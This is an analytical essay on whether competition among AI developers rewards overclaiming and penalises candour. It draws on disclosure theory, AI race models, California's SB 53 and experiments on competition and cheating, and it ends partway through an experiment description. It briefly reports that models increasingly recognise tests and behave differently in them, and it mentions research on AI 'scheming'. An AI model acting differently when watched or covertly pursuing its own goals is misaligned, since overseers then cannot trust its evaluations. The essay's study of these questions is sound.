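# Competition, overclaiming and candour in AI development

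## What overclaiming and candour mean, and what would show that competition affects them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for money, staff, customers and political support, and governments compete to have the strongest systems. According to a common claim, this competition distorts what developers tell others, because they win support by overclaiming (stating more than they can show) and lose it through candour (admitting limits or risks). Either effect could exist without the other.

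The claim matters for catastrophic risk because outsiders see little of an advanced AI system before its release. A company's board decides whether to release a model, investors whether to fund the next one, and governments whether to restrict either, largely based on what the developer tells them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on tests of the models. They add that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. If competition leads developers to exaggerate, boards, investors and governments may accept more danger than they realise.

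### Overclaiming, candour, caution and race

Overclaiming means stating more about a system's capability, safety or danger than the available evidence supports, whether knowingly or not. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, sets a strict standard for empirical evidence. It must come from well-designed, reproducible research, the result must hold outside the original experiment, and the wording of the claim must match what the researchers measured. A high score on a multiple-choice test, for example, does not establish that a model understands language.

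*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) offers a notation that makes the idea more exact. It treats a scientific claim as

C = Claim(h, s, b, m)

where h is the hypothesis, s the strength of the claim, b the boundary within which it applies, and m its status (possible, supported, demonstrated and so on). Suppose an AI system proposes a mechanism for a disease. A weak claim is that the system proposed a candidate that scientists can test. A moderate one is that the candidate received support in laboratory tests on specified cell lines. A strong claim makes the mechanism a general principle of the disease, and an overstrong one announces a clinically validated therapy. The hypothesis stays the same throughout. A speaker can therefore overclaim by raising s, widening b or promoting m, without misreporting a single measurement.

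Overclaiming differs from lying because an overclaimer may believe every word. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise some tests as tests and behave differently in them, so a company's staff may publish a safety score in good faith and still claim too much. Optimism is not overclaiming if the speaker labels it as optimism. On the same evidence, a founder overclaims by saying "this will work" but not by saying "I expect this to work, and I cannot yet show it".

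California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on advanced AI (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so some overclaims will be lawful. In securities cases, the Canadian law firm Torys writes in *AI Washing Litigation* (2026), courts may struggle to distinguish a statement that was misleading when made from an expectation that was not met. Hindsight can also hide an overclaim, because a claim that later comes true may have lacked support when the speaker made it.

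Candour means disclosing facts that may hurt the speaker, such as limits, failures, incidents, risks or uncertainty. It differs from modesty. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) uses "underclaiming" for dwelling on the limits of current systems, or on failures with adversarial examples (inputs chosen to make the system fail), while overlooking steady improvement and acceptable results in ordinary use. A developer who plays down a model's capabilities to keep regulators away is underclaiming, and is not being candid.

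Caution means acting on a known or suspected risk by delaying, restricting or cancelling something. A company can show caution or candour without the other. It may publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model the same day, or cancel a model and tell nobody why.

A race is a contest in which the reward depends on being first or ahead of rivals, not only on performing well. Most competition is not a race; the second-best bakery in a town can still make a good living. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe AI development as increasingly a winner-take-all contest in which the leader gains market share, the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, define "competitive dynamics" as rapid development and deployment by AI developers or states for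 strategic or economic advantage, which increases the risk that they release unsafe systems. That definition suits a list of risks, but it can't be used to test whether racing causes harm, because it already includes the harm.

### Claims about capability, safety and danger

A few terms recur in disputes over such claims. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models; SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it can change the model's score. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and risks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues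 count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its claims.

Capability claims usually start from a benchmark, and when they go wrong, the error is usually in how they describe the score. Oh (2026), in *Position*, points out that calling a model "state of the art" implies that it meaningfully outperforms the alternatives on most tasks, whereas a slightly higher average score shows only that it has the top average. Claims can also understate capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines academic evaluations of older models, whose results may show little about what AI can currently do. In the notation above, the fault is in b.

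Safety claims require a further inference. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates the descriptive statement that a model achieves a certain score from the normative one that it is safe enough, or that its developer has adequately reduced the risks. One of its examples is "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on a named benchmark. To check that statement, an outsider needs the prompts, the rules for judging answers, the scoring guide and the exact model version, and developers typically withhold some of these. Concluding that the model is "safe enough" also requires a reason to think that the other 6% is tolerable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes an absolute claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, from a marginal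 one, that it is at least as safe as an earlier version or a comparable system. The marginal claim is easier to support, but it can be true even if both systems are dangerous. A search that finds no danger is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because testers with limited access or resources often miss faults, as Bengio and colleagues stress.

Warnings about AI can go beyond the evidence as easily as reassurances can. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* finds overclaiming both among technology enthusiasts and among those who predict that AI will destroy humanity. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) borrows the term "criti-hype" for criticism that focuses on the harms of systems that work too well, when many systems still fail at basic tasks. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a narrower criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own.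 It argues that many of the claims rely on anecdotes, as they did in the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s. The paper does not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models.

Even the term "catastrophic risk" means different things in different sources. SB 53 defines it as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues start their catastrophic category at examples such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Their threshold is 20,000 times higher in people and 100 times higher in money, so a warning of "catastrophic risk" conveys little unless the speaker says which meaning is intended. A developer's warning that its own model could help an attacker also admits a risk and advertises a powerful model at the same time.

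### Who rewards claims, and what they can check

Developers want capital from investors, revenue from customers, skilled work from recruits, and permission, contracts or protection from governments. These four audiences differ a good deal in what they can verify.

Investors can read accounts, question customers and have experts try a product. In the United States they can also sue, or hope that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, will act against "AI washing", which means misleading investors or customers about a product's use of AI or what that AI can do. But lawsuits and SEC action come only after investors have committed their money. Reliable figures can also be scarce. The Business Times' *The AI boom is threatened by an epidemic of unreliable numbers* notes that press reports a week apart put OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion and at nearly $50 billion.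 The information investors need most is about the future. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) argues that the question is now less whether firms overstate their use of AI than whether their enormous spending on it can reasonably produce profits, which no audit can settle in advance.

Customers are in the best position to check everyday capability, because they can run the product on their own work and cancel if it disappoints. They are badly placed to check safety, because a rare failure will not show up in a trial month and they will not see harm that falls on strangers. Grey and Segerie suggest that customers, who struggle to evaluate AI safety, may put features and performance first.

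Job candidates can judge a company's published research and the people they meet at interview, but they cannot inspect unreleased models or the results of internal safety tests. They may see these after they join, but by then they may also own shares and be bound by confidentiality.

Of the four, only governments can compel disclosure. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish its safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, and state how far third-party evaluators took part. It must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and the state can receive a report without verifying it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as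 a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

All four audiences can rely on others to check developers' claims. Independent evaluators help where developers give them access. Rivals may also help, because they have the expertise to spot a false claim and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition could therefore, in principle, make developers more honest.

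### Four predictions

If competition rewards overclaiming and punishes candour, four things should be observable.

1. Claims inflate more where rivalry is stronger. The comparison has to hold the underlying evidence fixed, since a developer with better results may properly make bolder claims. Finding that claims are equally inflated without rivals, or more accurate with them, would count against the prediction.

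2. Candour costs the speaker. After disclosing a limit or a risk, a developer should lose money, staff, customers or influence compared with a similar developer who kept quiet. A developer who gains trust and business by the disclosure is a counterexample.

3. Decisions that rest on these claims get worse. "Worse" has to mean worse than the decision that the same people would have made with accurate information. A bad outcome is not enough to show this, because sound decisions sometimes end badly and reckless ones sometimes end well.

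4. Checking weakens all three effects. Where outsiders can test a claim cheaply and soon, inflation should shrink, candour should cost less, and decisions should improve.

Each of these can fail independently. Listeners who expect exaggeration may discount it, in which case claims become more inflated but decisions are hardly worse. That discounting also gives each speaker an incentive to exaggerate when others do. The penalty for candour might also exist only with some audiences. For example, an admission that frightens investors could reassure a regulator.

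### Other explanations for the same facts

Inflated claims in a competitive industry may have causes other than competition, such as selection. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to found AI companies than people who doubt it, and they would probably make the same claims if they had no rivals. If so, their private messages should match their public statements, and their claims should not shrink when a competitor drops out. The effects of selection and competition are hard to separate completely, because investors choosing among many founders may back the most optimistic. Competition would then lead to more sincere enthusiasts running AI companies without changing what anyone believes.

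Fraud also occurs without competition to build better AI. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes alleged confidence schemes that offered investors trading bots which, according to the SEC, did not exist. The need for funding alone can lead developers to exaggerate without committing fraud. Thais describes a "novelty trap", a term from the scholar Rayner, in which expectations of quick innovation and returns lead researchers to exaggerate the speed and originality of their work and play down safety and reliability. A sole developer with impatient backers would be under the same pressure. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to compare developers who need money equally badly but face different numbers of rivals.

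Fast technical progress can also make bold claims come true. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* gives the example of parity in machine translation, a claim that looked much more reasonable by 2025. Such a claim may still have been an overclaim when its author made it, but it probably did less damage than one that never came true, and audiences who remember it have some reason to believe the next one. Anyone scoring old claims therefore has to record the date, the wording and the evidence then available, and do the same for sceptics' predictions.

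### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal model derives behaviour from stated assumptions about rewards and information. It can prove that competition creates an incentive to exaggerate under those assumptions, and show which changes would remove that incentive, but it can't prove that the assumptions fit any actual company. Experiments give the best evidence of cause because researchers set the level of competition and randomly assign participants to it. However, the stakes are small, and experiments on language models are mainly evidence about language models.

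Statistical studies of other industries and of science cover many cases in which real money and careers were at stake. But strong competition is rarely assigned at random, and crowded fields differ from less crowded ones in other ways. Case histories show the order of events, including who knew of a problem, whom they told, and what those people then decided. Investigators mostly write them after disasters, so few cover firms that competed hard and told the truth.

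In AI, comparing developers' public claims with later evidence can establish that they overclaimed. It cannot easily establish why, because every frontier developer has rivals, which leaves no developer free of competition to compare them with. Insiders can describe motives that outsiders cannot observe, but those who come forward are a small and unrepresentative group, and some have grievances or hold shares. The money, staff and contracts that a company gains or loses after a public warning bear directly on the second prediction, provided that no other event at the time explains the change. Safety policies are dated documents, so researchers can trace how commitments change. If a developer loosens a commitment and names its competitors as the reason, competition either drove the decision or gave the developer an excuse for it.

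Rivalry between states has the highest stakes, but it offers few cases, and part of the record is still secret. Safeguards help test the fourth prediction. If claims become more accurate after inspectors arrive, checking probably helped, unless the race slowed at the same time.

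## What formal models predict

Under certain conditions, a seller will tell buyers everything about a product, including its faults, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling. It is the best-known theoretical result about disclosure, and it counts against the idea that candour puts sellers at a competitive disadvantage.

### Why a seller might reveal everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. He may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he labels a box "at least six", a buyer reasons that a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the box must hold exactly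 six. If the label is blank, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

An example shows why the process is called unravelling. Products have a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common, and buyers at first pay 3, the average, for any product whose quality the seller does not state. Sellers of 4s and 5s can earn more by stating the quality, so they do. The remaining unlabelled products now average 2, which gives sellers of 3s a reason to state theirs. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers of 2s do the same. Only sellers of 1s stay silent, and buyers know that any unlabelled product is a 1. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar conclusion about salesmen, whose customers expect any information they withhold to be unfavourable.

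This result does not require competition. When there are many sellers, good ones have a reason to distinguish themselves, but Grossman shows that a monopolist selling to strangers he will never meet again would also disclose everything. Where buyers cannot verify quality but can see whether a product breaks down, a warranty can replace the disclosure, because buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than full cover is hiding poor quality.

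If AI developers were in this position, those with reliable models would prove it and customers would assume the worst of the others, so a developer could not gain by concealing a fault.

### Which conditions fail for AI

Grossman limits the argument to statements that third parties can check afterwards at negligible cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not qualify, mainly because "best" is too vague to test. AI developers make both kinds of claim. An outsider can check a model's price, its speed or, if the developer publishes the harness, its score on a public benchmark. A claim that a model is "safe enough" is closer to the doctor's claim. Unravelling therefore gives developers a reason to be open about what others can easily check, and much less reason to be open about catastrophic risk.

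*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling also breaks down when listeners are unsure whether the speaker has the relevant information. Suppose that half of all models have a dangerous flaw, and that developers who test for it publish clean results and hide bad ones. If outsiders know that every developer runs the test, silence proves that the flaw exists. If only 60% of developers run it, silence raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 71%, and if only 20% do, to about 56%. A developer hiding a bad result can then claim not to have run the test. This claim is fairly believable in AI, where outsiders often do not know which tests a company has run. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that even developers understand little about how their general-purpose models work. A legal duty to run specified tests would restore part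 of the unravelling argument, because silence would have fewer innocent explanations.

To read silence as bad news, an audience must also know which news would be bad. All buyers of apples prefer more of them, but evidence that a model can break into computer networks may attract an investor and alarm a regulator. The investor would therefore take silence to mean that the model is weak, while the regulator would take it to mean that the model is dangerous. The price mechanism also fails when the harm falls on third parties, because customers have little reason to pay less for a model that endangers someone else. A warranty doesn't solve this problem if the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

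Finally, Grossman assumes that no one lies. That is reasonable when checking is free and certain, because a liar would always be caught. When checking is slow or unreliable, a developer has to decide whether to exaggerate.

### A contest in which honesty loses

In this example with invented numbers, two equally good developers compete for a contract worth 100. The customer awards it to whoever makes the higher claim and splits it if the claims are equal. An overclaimer has a probability q = 0.2 of later being caught and fined F = 150, so the expected fine is qF = 30.

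| | Rival is honest | Rival overclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is honest | 50 | 0 |
| Developer overclaims | 100 − 30 = 70 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

The entries show the developer's own expected payoff. If its rival is honest, the developer gets 70 by overclaiming and 50 by telling the truth. If its rival overclaims, it gets 20 by overclaiming and nothing by telling the truth. Overclaiming is better either way, so both developers do it and each gets 20, although each would have got 50 if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

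In both columns, overclaiming adds 50 to expected revenue and costs qF in expected fines, so honesty is the better choice once qF exceeds 50. That would require a chance of detection above one third if the fine is 150, or a fine above 250 if the chance of detection is 0.2.

The timing of the check also matters. In the example, an overclaimer keeps the contract even if someone later exposes the claim. Suppose instead that the customer checks before paying and gives the contract to the other developer if it finds an overclaim (and to nobody if it catches both). A lone overclaimer now expects 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50, the same as if it were honest. Against an overclaiming rival, an honest developer expects 20, because the rival may be caught, while an overclaimer expects 18. Overclaiming therefore no longer earns more than honesty, even though the fine and the chance of detection are unchanged. Investors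 in AI are usually in the first situation, because lawsuits come after they have committed their money.

With four equally good developers and the original rules, each gets 25 if all are honest, and a lone overclaimer still gets 70, so honesty is harder to sustain than with two. But once three of them overclaim, each of the three gets about 3, and the fourth would lose 5 by joining them. The number of overclaimers therefore stops at three, as it would with ten developers. The prediction that claims inflate more where rivalry is stronger thus depends on what one counts. In this example, a third developer adds another overclaimer, but any further developers stay honest and lose out.

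The customer loses nothing in this example, because both developers would do the job equally well. Overclaiming harms the customer only if it lets a worse developer beat a better one. The example also assumes that the customer believes every claim.

### Exaggeration that fools nobody

Exaggeration can persist even when the audience recognises it. In 1989 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of managers who care about today's share price as well as the firm's long-term value. Investors cannot observe the firm's underlying profitability, so they estimate it from current earnings. Managers can raise current earnings at the expense of larger future ones, for instance by cutting worthwhile investment. Investors know this and subtract the boost they expect.

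Suppose a firm's underlying earnings are 50 and investors expect managers to add 10. A manager who reports 60 gets the correct valuation of 50. One who honestly reports 50 gets a valuation of 40, because investors subtract the 10 anyway. The manager cannot change what investors expect, and each extra unit of reported earnings raises their estimate by one unit. He therefore keeps inflating until the next unit would cost the firm more than he gains from the higher share price. In equilibrium, investors correctly guess how much he adds, but the firm still bears the cost of the inflation, a result economists call signal-jamming.

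By the same logic, an honest AI developer could lose sales. If customers take 10 points off every company's claimed performance, they will rate a developer that truthfully claims 50 at 40. They will rate a weaker rival that claims 55 when its true level is 45 at 45, and the rival will win the sale. The honest developer could avoid this markdown only by letting someone verify its figure or by sending a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that would be too expensive for a company that did not mean it.

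Customers who discount developers' claims get the right ranking if every developer exaggerates by the same amount, but they make mistakes when some exaggerate more than others and outsiders can't tell which.

Stein's managers have no competitors in their product market, so pressure from investors alone is enough to drive their behaviour. Rivalry may increase that pressure by making the next round of funding or the next contract more urgent, but the model does not establish this. The managers also make no false statements, because they really do earn the reported money early and at a cost. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer who improves a benchmark score with effort that would have been better spent on making the AI model useful.

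### Racing to the precipice

The models that deal directly with AI races mostly concern how carefully developers work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

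c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions matter.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill largely decides the race when μ is high, but a team can overtake others by cutting corners when μ is low.

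Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is the one in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this, it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now faces an additional disaster risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

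s = μ / (en)

and if this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second-place team. The leader sets its safety level, s, to Δ/e, which is just low enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own precautions to try to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions.

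In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for three sets of values, which are illustrations, not forecasts.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
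| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the first row, knowing rivals' capability adds to the danger because teams sometimes learn that the race is close, and the leader then gives up most of its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues point out that in the last row, where enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage, it is instead safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

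Candour can therefore be harmful. A developer that admits to being slightly behind the leader may cause the leader to drop its precautions. Admitting to being far behind has the opposite effect, because the leader is under less pressure to rush. Both admissions concern a developer's position in the race. The model does not include disclosures of accidents or faults in developers' systems, so it gives no reason to conceal them.

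The harmful effect also depends on how reliably the strongest team wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that Armstrong and colleagues make the highest score win for certain, although research involves luck. In their version, two states with scores k₁ and k₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

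where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 99% chance when m = 10. Public knowledge of capabilities can reveal a wide gap, so that the states compete less, or a narrow one, so that they cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when m is high. Otherwise public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Whether developers should keep their progress secret therefore depends on whether a small lead in AI settles the contest, which neither model can determine.

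### Why a firm might race towards a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

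They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that does so, yet firms still race. With fewer firms, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of its authors work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

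It can be rational for a firm to race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and that the probability of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and losing to a rival is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be the one that does.

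The model shows that the chief executive of an AI company could sincerely warn that the technology is dangerous while spending billions on it. The same executive might sincerely ask for regulation, because common rules would let the firm slow down without losing ground. But an executive who wanted publicity could say the same things, so the model can't show whether any particular executive is sincere.

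Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, more resources may make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals then slow down too.

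### Releasing too early and waiting for someone else

Choi and colleagues examine when firms release a product that may be unsafe. Their model has two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 per period. An unsafe product costs it L in liability and costs society D, which is at least L. A firm can release in the first period, which reveals whether its product is safe, or spend that period on private tests that detect an unsafe product with probability β and never flag a safe one. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, a clean test lowers the probability that the product is unsafe from 50% to about 17%.

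The model represents competition in two ways. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market, a share k, when its rival arrives. The two technologies also have correlated risks, measured by ρ, because developers build their systems in similar ways.

Even a monopolist may release a product too early if it pays for too little of the harm. Its incentives match society's only when L = D/(1 + C), where L is the harm the firm pays for, D is the total harm, and C is consumers' benefit from a safe product as a multiple of the firm's. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm, for example, the firm has to bear a third of the harm. Choi and colleagues isolate the effect of competition by comparing two rivals with two firms that coordinate to maximise their joint profit.

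With perfect tests (β = 1), firms learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn by waiting. Suppose that the expected profit from an untested release in a single period is negative:

E = (1 − λ) − λL < 0

Coordinating firms would then both wait. A rival, however, may gain from getting in first. That gain is

G = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

where δ is the weight firms give to the second period. If G exceeds the expected loss |E|, both firms release early whatever the other does. If G lies between half the loss and the whole of it, each releases early only if it expects the other to, and Choi and colleagues attribute this to the fear of missing out. If G is smaller still, both wait.

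Small changes in risk can change whether firms rush or wait. For example, with L = 1, δ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and k = 0.8, both firms rush at λ = 0.52, where the loss is 0.04 and the gain about 0.11. At λ = 0.55 the loss is 0.10 and the gain is slightly smaller than the loss, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At λ = 0.60 the loss is 0.20 and the gain about 0.08, so both wait. A larger first-mover advantage makes rushing more likely. So does a stronger correlation, because it raises the probability that both products are safe and the firms have to share the market.

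Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. If the risks are perfectly correlated and the tests are poor, a firm can learn from a rival's release whether its own product is safe, without releasing it. Each firm then prefers to let the other go first, and one or both may wait even when an early release would raise their joint profit. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and cause no further harm, so it does not cover irreversible catastrophes.

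### From safety effort to public claims

Race models concern safety effort and the timing of releases, and few include public claims. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how careful to be, but they cannot boast or mislead. The firms in the model of Choi and colleagues keep their test results private and cannot announce false ones. Choi and colleagues mention two related lines of work. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) study races to invest first and find that disclosing private information can reduce or worsen the rush, but they leave out harm to society. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model firms that can investigate the possible harms of their innovations and disclose them.

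A result about precautions therefore applies to honesty only with a further assumption. A developer that has cut safety work plausibly has more to hide, and so more reason to overclaim about safety, but this does not follow from any of the race models described here.

False claims could also change how others race. The political scientist James Fearon describes a similar problem before wars, when states may misrepresent their strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others (2021) in which a competitor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, which raises the risk. They also cite work by Bimpikis and others (2019) in which competitors give up when they learn that they are far behind. A developer that exaggerates its progress might therefore provoke its rivals into cutting safety or persuade them to drop out, depending on how large a lead they believe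 it has.

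## Experiments with people and with language models

The developers in the formal models exaggerate or cut corners whenever they gain from it. Real people might not, because many dislike lying even when nobody could catch them. Experimenters can test this by paying participants, assigning some of them at random to compete, and comparing them with the rest.

### Forty-five tests of one question

Earlier laboratory studies, each with its own design, disagreed about whether competition makes people behave less morally. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore asked many research teams to design a test independently. They picked 50 of 95 proposals at random, and 45 of those teams took part. Each team wrote a short online experiment with a competitive and a non-competitive version, using real money and no deception. In January 2022 the organisers randomly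 assigned 18,123 people to the 90 versions, about 400 per design. The teams had registered their analyses in advance and every analysis counted, so no team could leave out a disappointing result.

Twenty-three of the designs measured cheating or deception. The others mostly measured gifts to charity or generosity towards other participants. In one of the cheating designs, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores. Everyone earned £0.10 per reported answer, and in the competitive version a participant earned another £0.70 for reporting more than a randomly chosen rival. The competitive version adds a rival but also raises the payoff from lying, so the design can't fully separate the effects of the two.

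Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The pooled effect was d = −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. Here d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual behaviour. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

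Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour, two that it improved behaviour, and 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues calculate that a researcher who picked one of these designs at random and ran it could expect a result anywhere between d = −0.48 and d = 0.31. The half of the designs that the other teams rated more highly gave no clear evidence of harm. Together, the kind of behaviour, the use of prize money and whether cheating helped a participant win explained only about 6% of the variation between designs. A single experiment on competition and honesty is therefore weak evidence, whatever its result.

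### Who cheats in a tournament

The average effect could be small because competition changes only some people's behaviour. In Schwieren and Weichselbaumer's *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (a 2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2010), 65 students in Barcelona solved computer mazes for 30 minutes. The experimenters paid them based on totals the students recorded themselves. Hidden software tracked how many mazes each student actually solved and whether they used forbidden aids, such as a button that solved the maze automatically.

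All the students received €3 for turning up. Thirty-two of them also earned €0.30 for every maze they reported. The other 33 competed in groups of six, in which only the student with the highest reported total earned anything more, at €1.80 per maze. Reporting 30 mazes therefore earned a student €9 under the first scheme and €54 for winning under the second, on top of the €3.

In Schwieren and Weichselbaumer's maze experiment, competition barely changed the share of students who cheated, from 12 of 32 to 14 of 33. The result changed when the researchers separated the students who had solved fewer mazes than the median from the rest.

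| | Paid per maze | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker students who cheated | 4 of 14 | 10 of 17 |
| Stronger students who cheated | 8 of 18 | 4 of 16 |
| Average exaggeration by weaker students | 1.9 mazes | 4.9 mazes |
| Average exaggeration by stronger students | 0.9 mazes | 0.8 mazes |

Weaker students cheated more under competition, while the change among stronger students could easily be due to chance. The groups are small, and the increase in the number of weaker students who cheated is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046 on a one-tailed test). The students did not know their rivals' scores, so the weaker ones were less skilled but did not know whether they were behind. Only one student won a tournament by cheating.

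Schwieren and Weichselbaumer doubt that the pattern would hold where competitors are closely matched. In elite sport, a little cheating can decide who wins, and some top performers take drugs. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a small advantage similarly gives up most of its safety precautions.

Gneezy and colleagues used the same maze game in 2003 under close supervision, and their participants solved more mazes when they competed. The unsupervised students in Barcelona solved no more mazes in the tournament (25.2 on average) than when paid per maze (26.1). Perhaps competition leads to effort when cheating is hard and to false reports when it is easy, but the two studies also differed in their participants and in the time allowed.

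### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han studied caution rather than honesty in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

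If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

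Under these rules, a player could earn much more by taking a little risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them even in the riskiest version. In that version, always choosing unsafe against a safe opponent would be a mistake, because the expected payoff is about 12 units.

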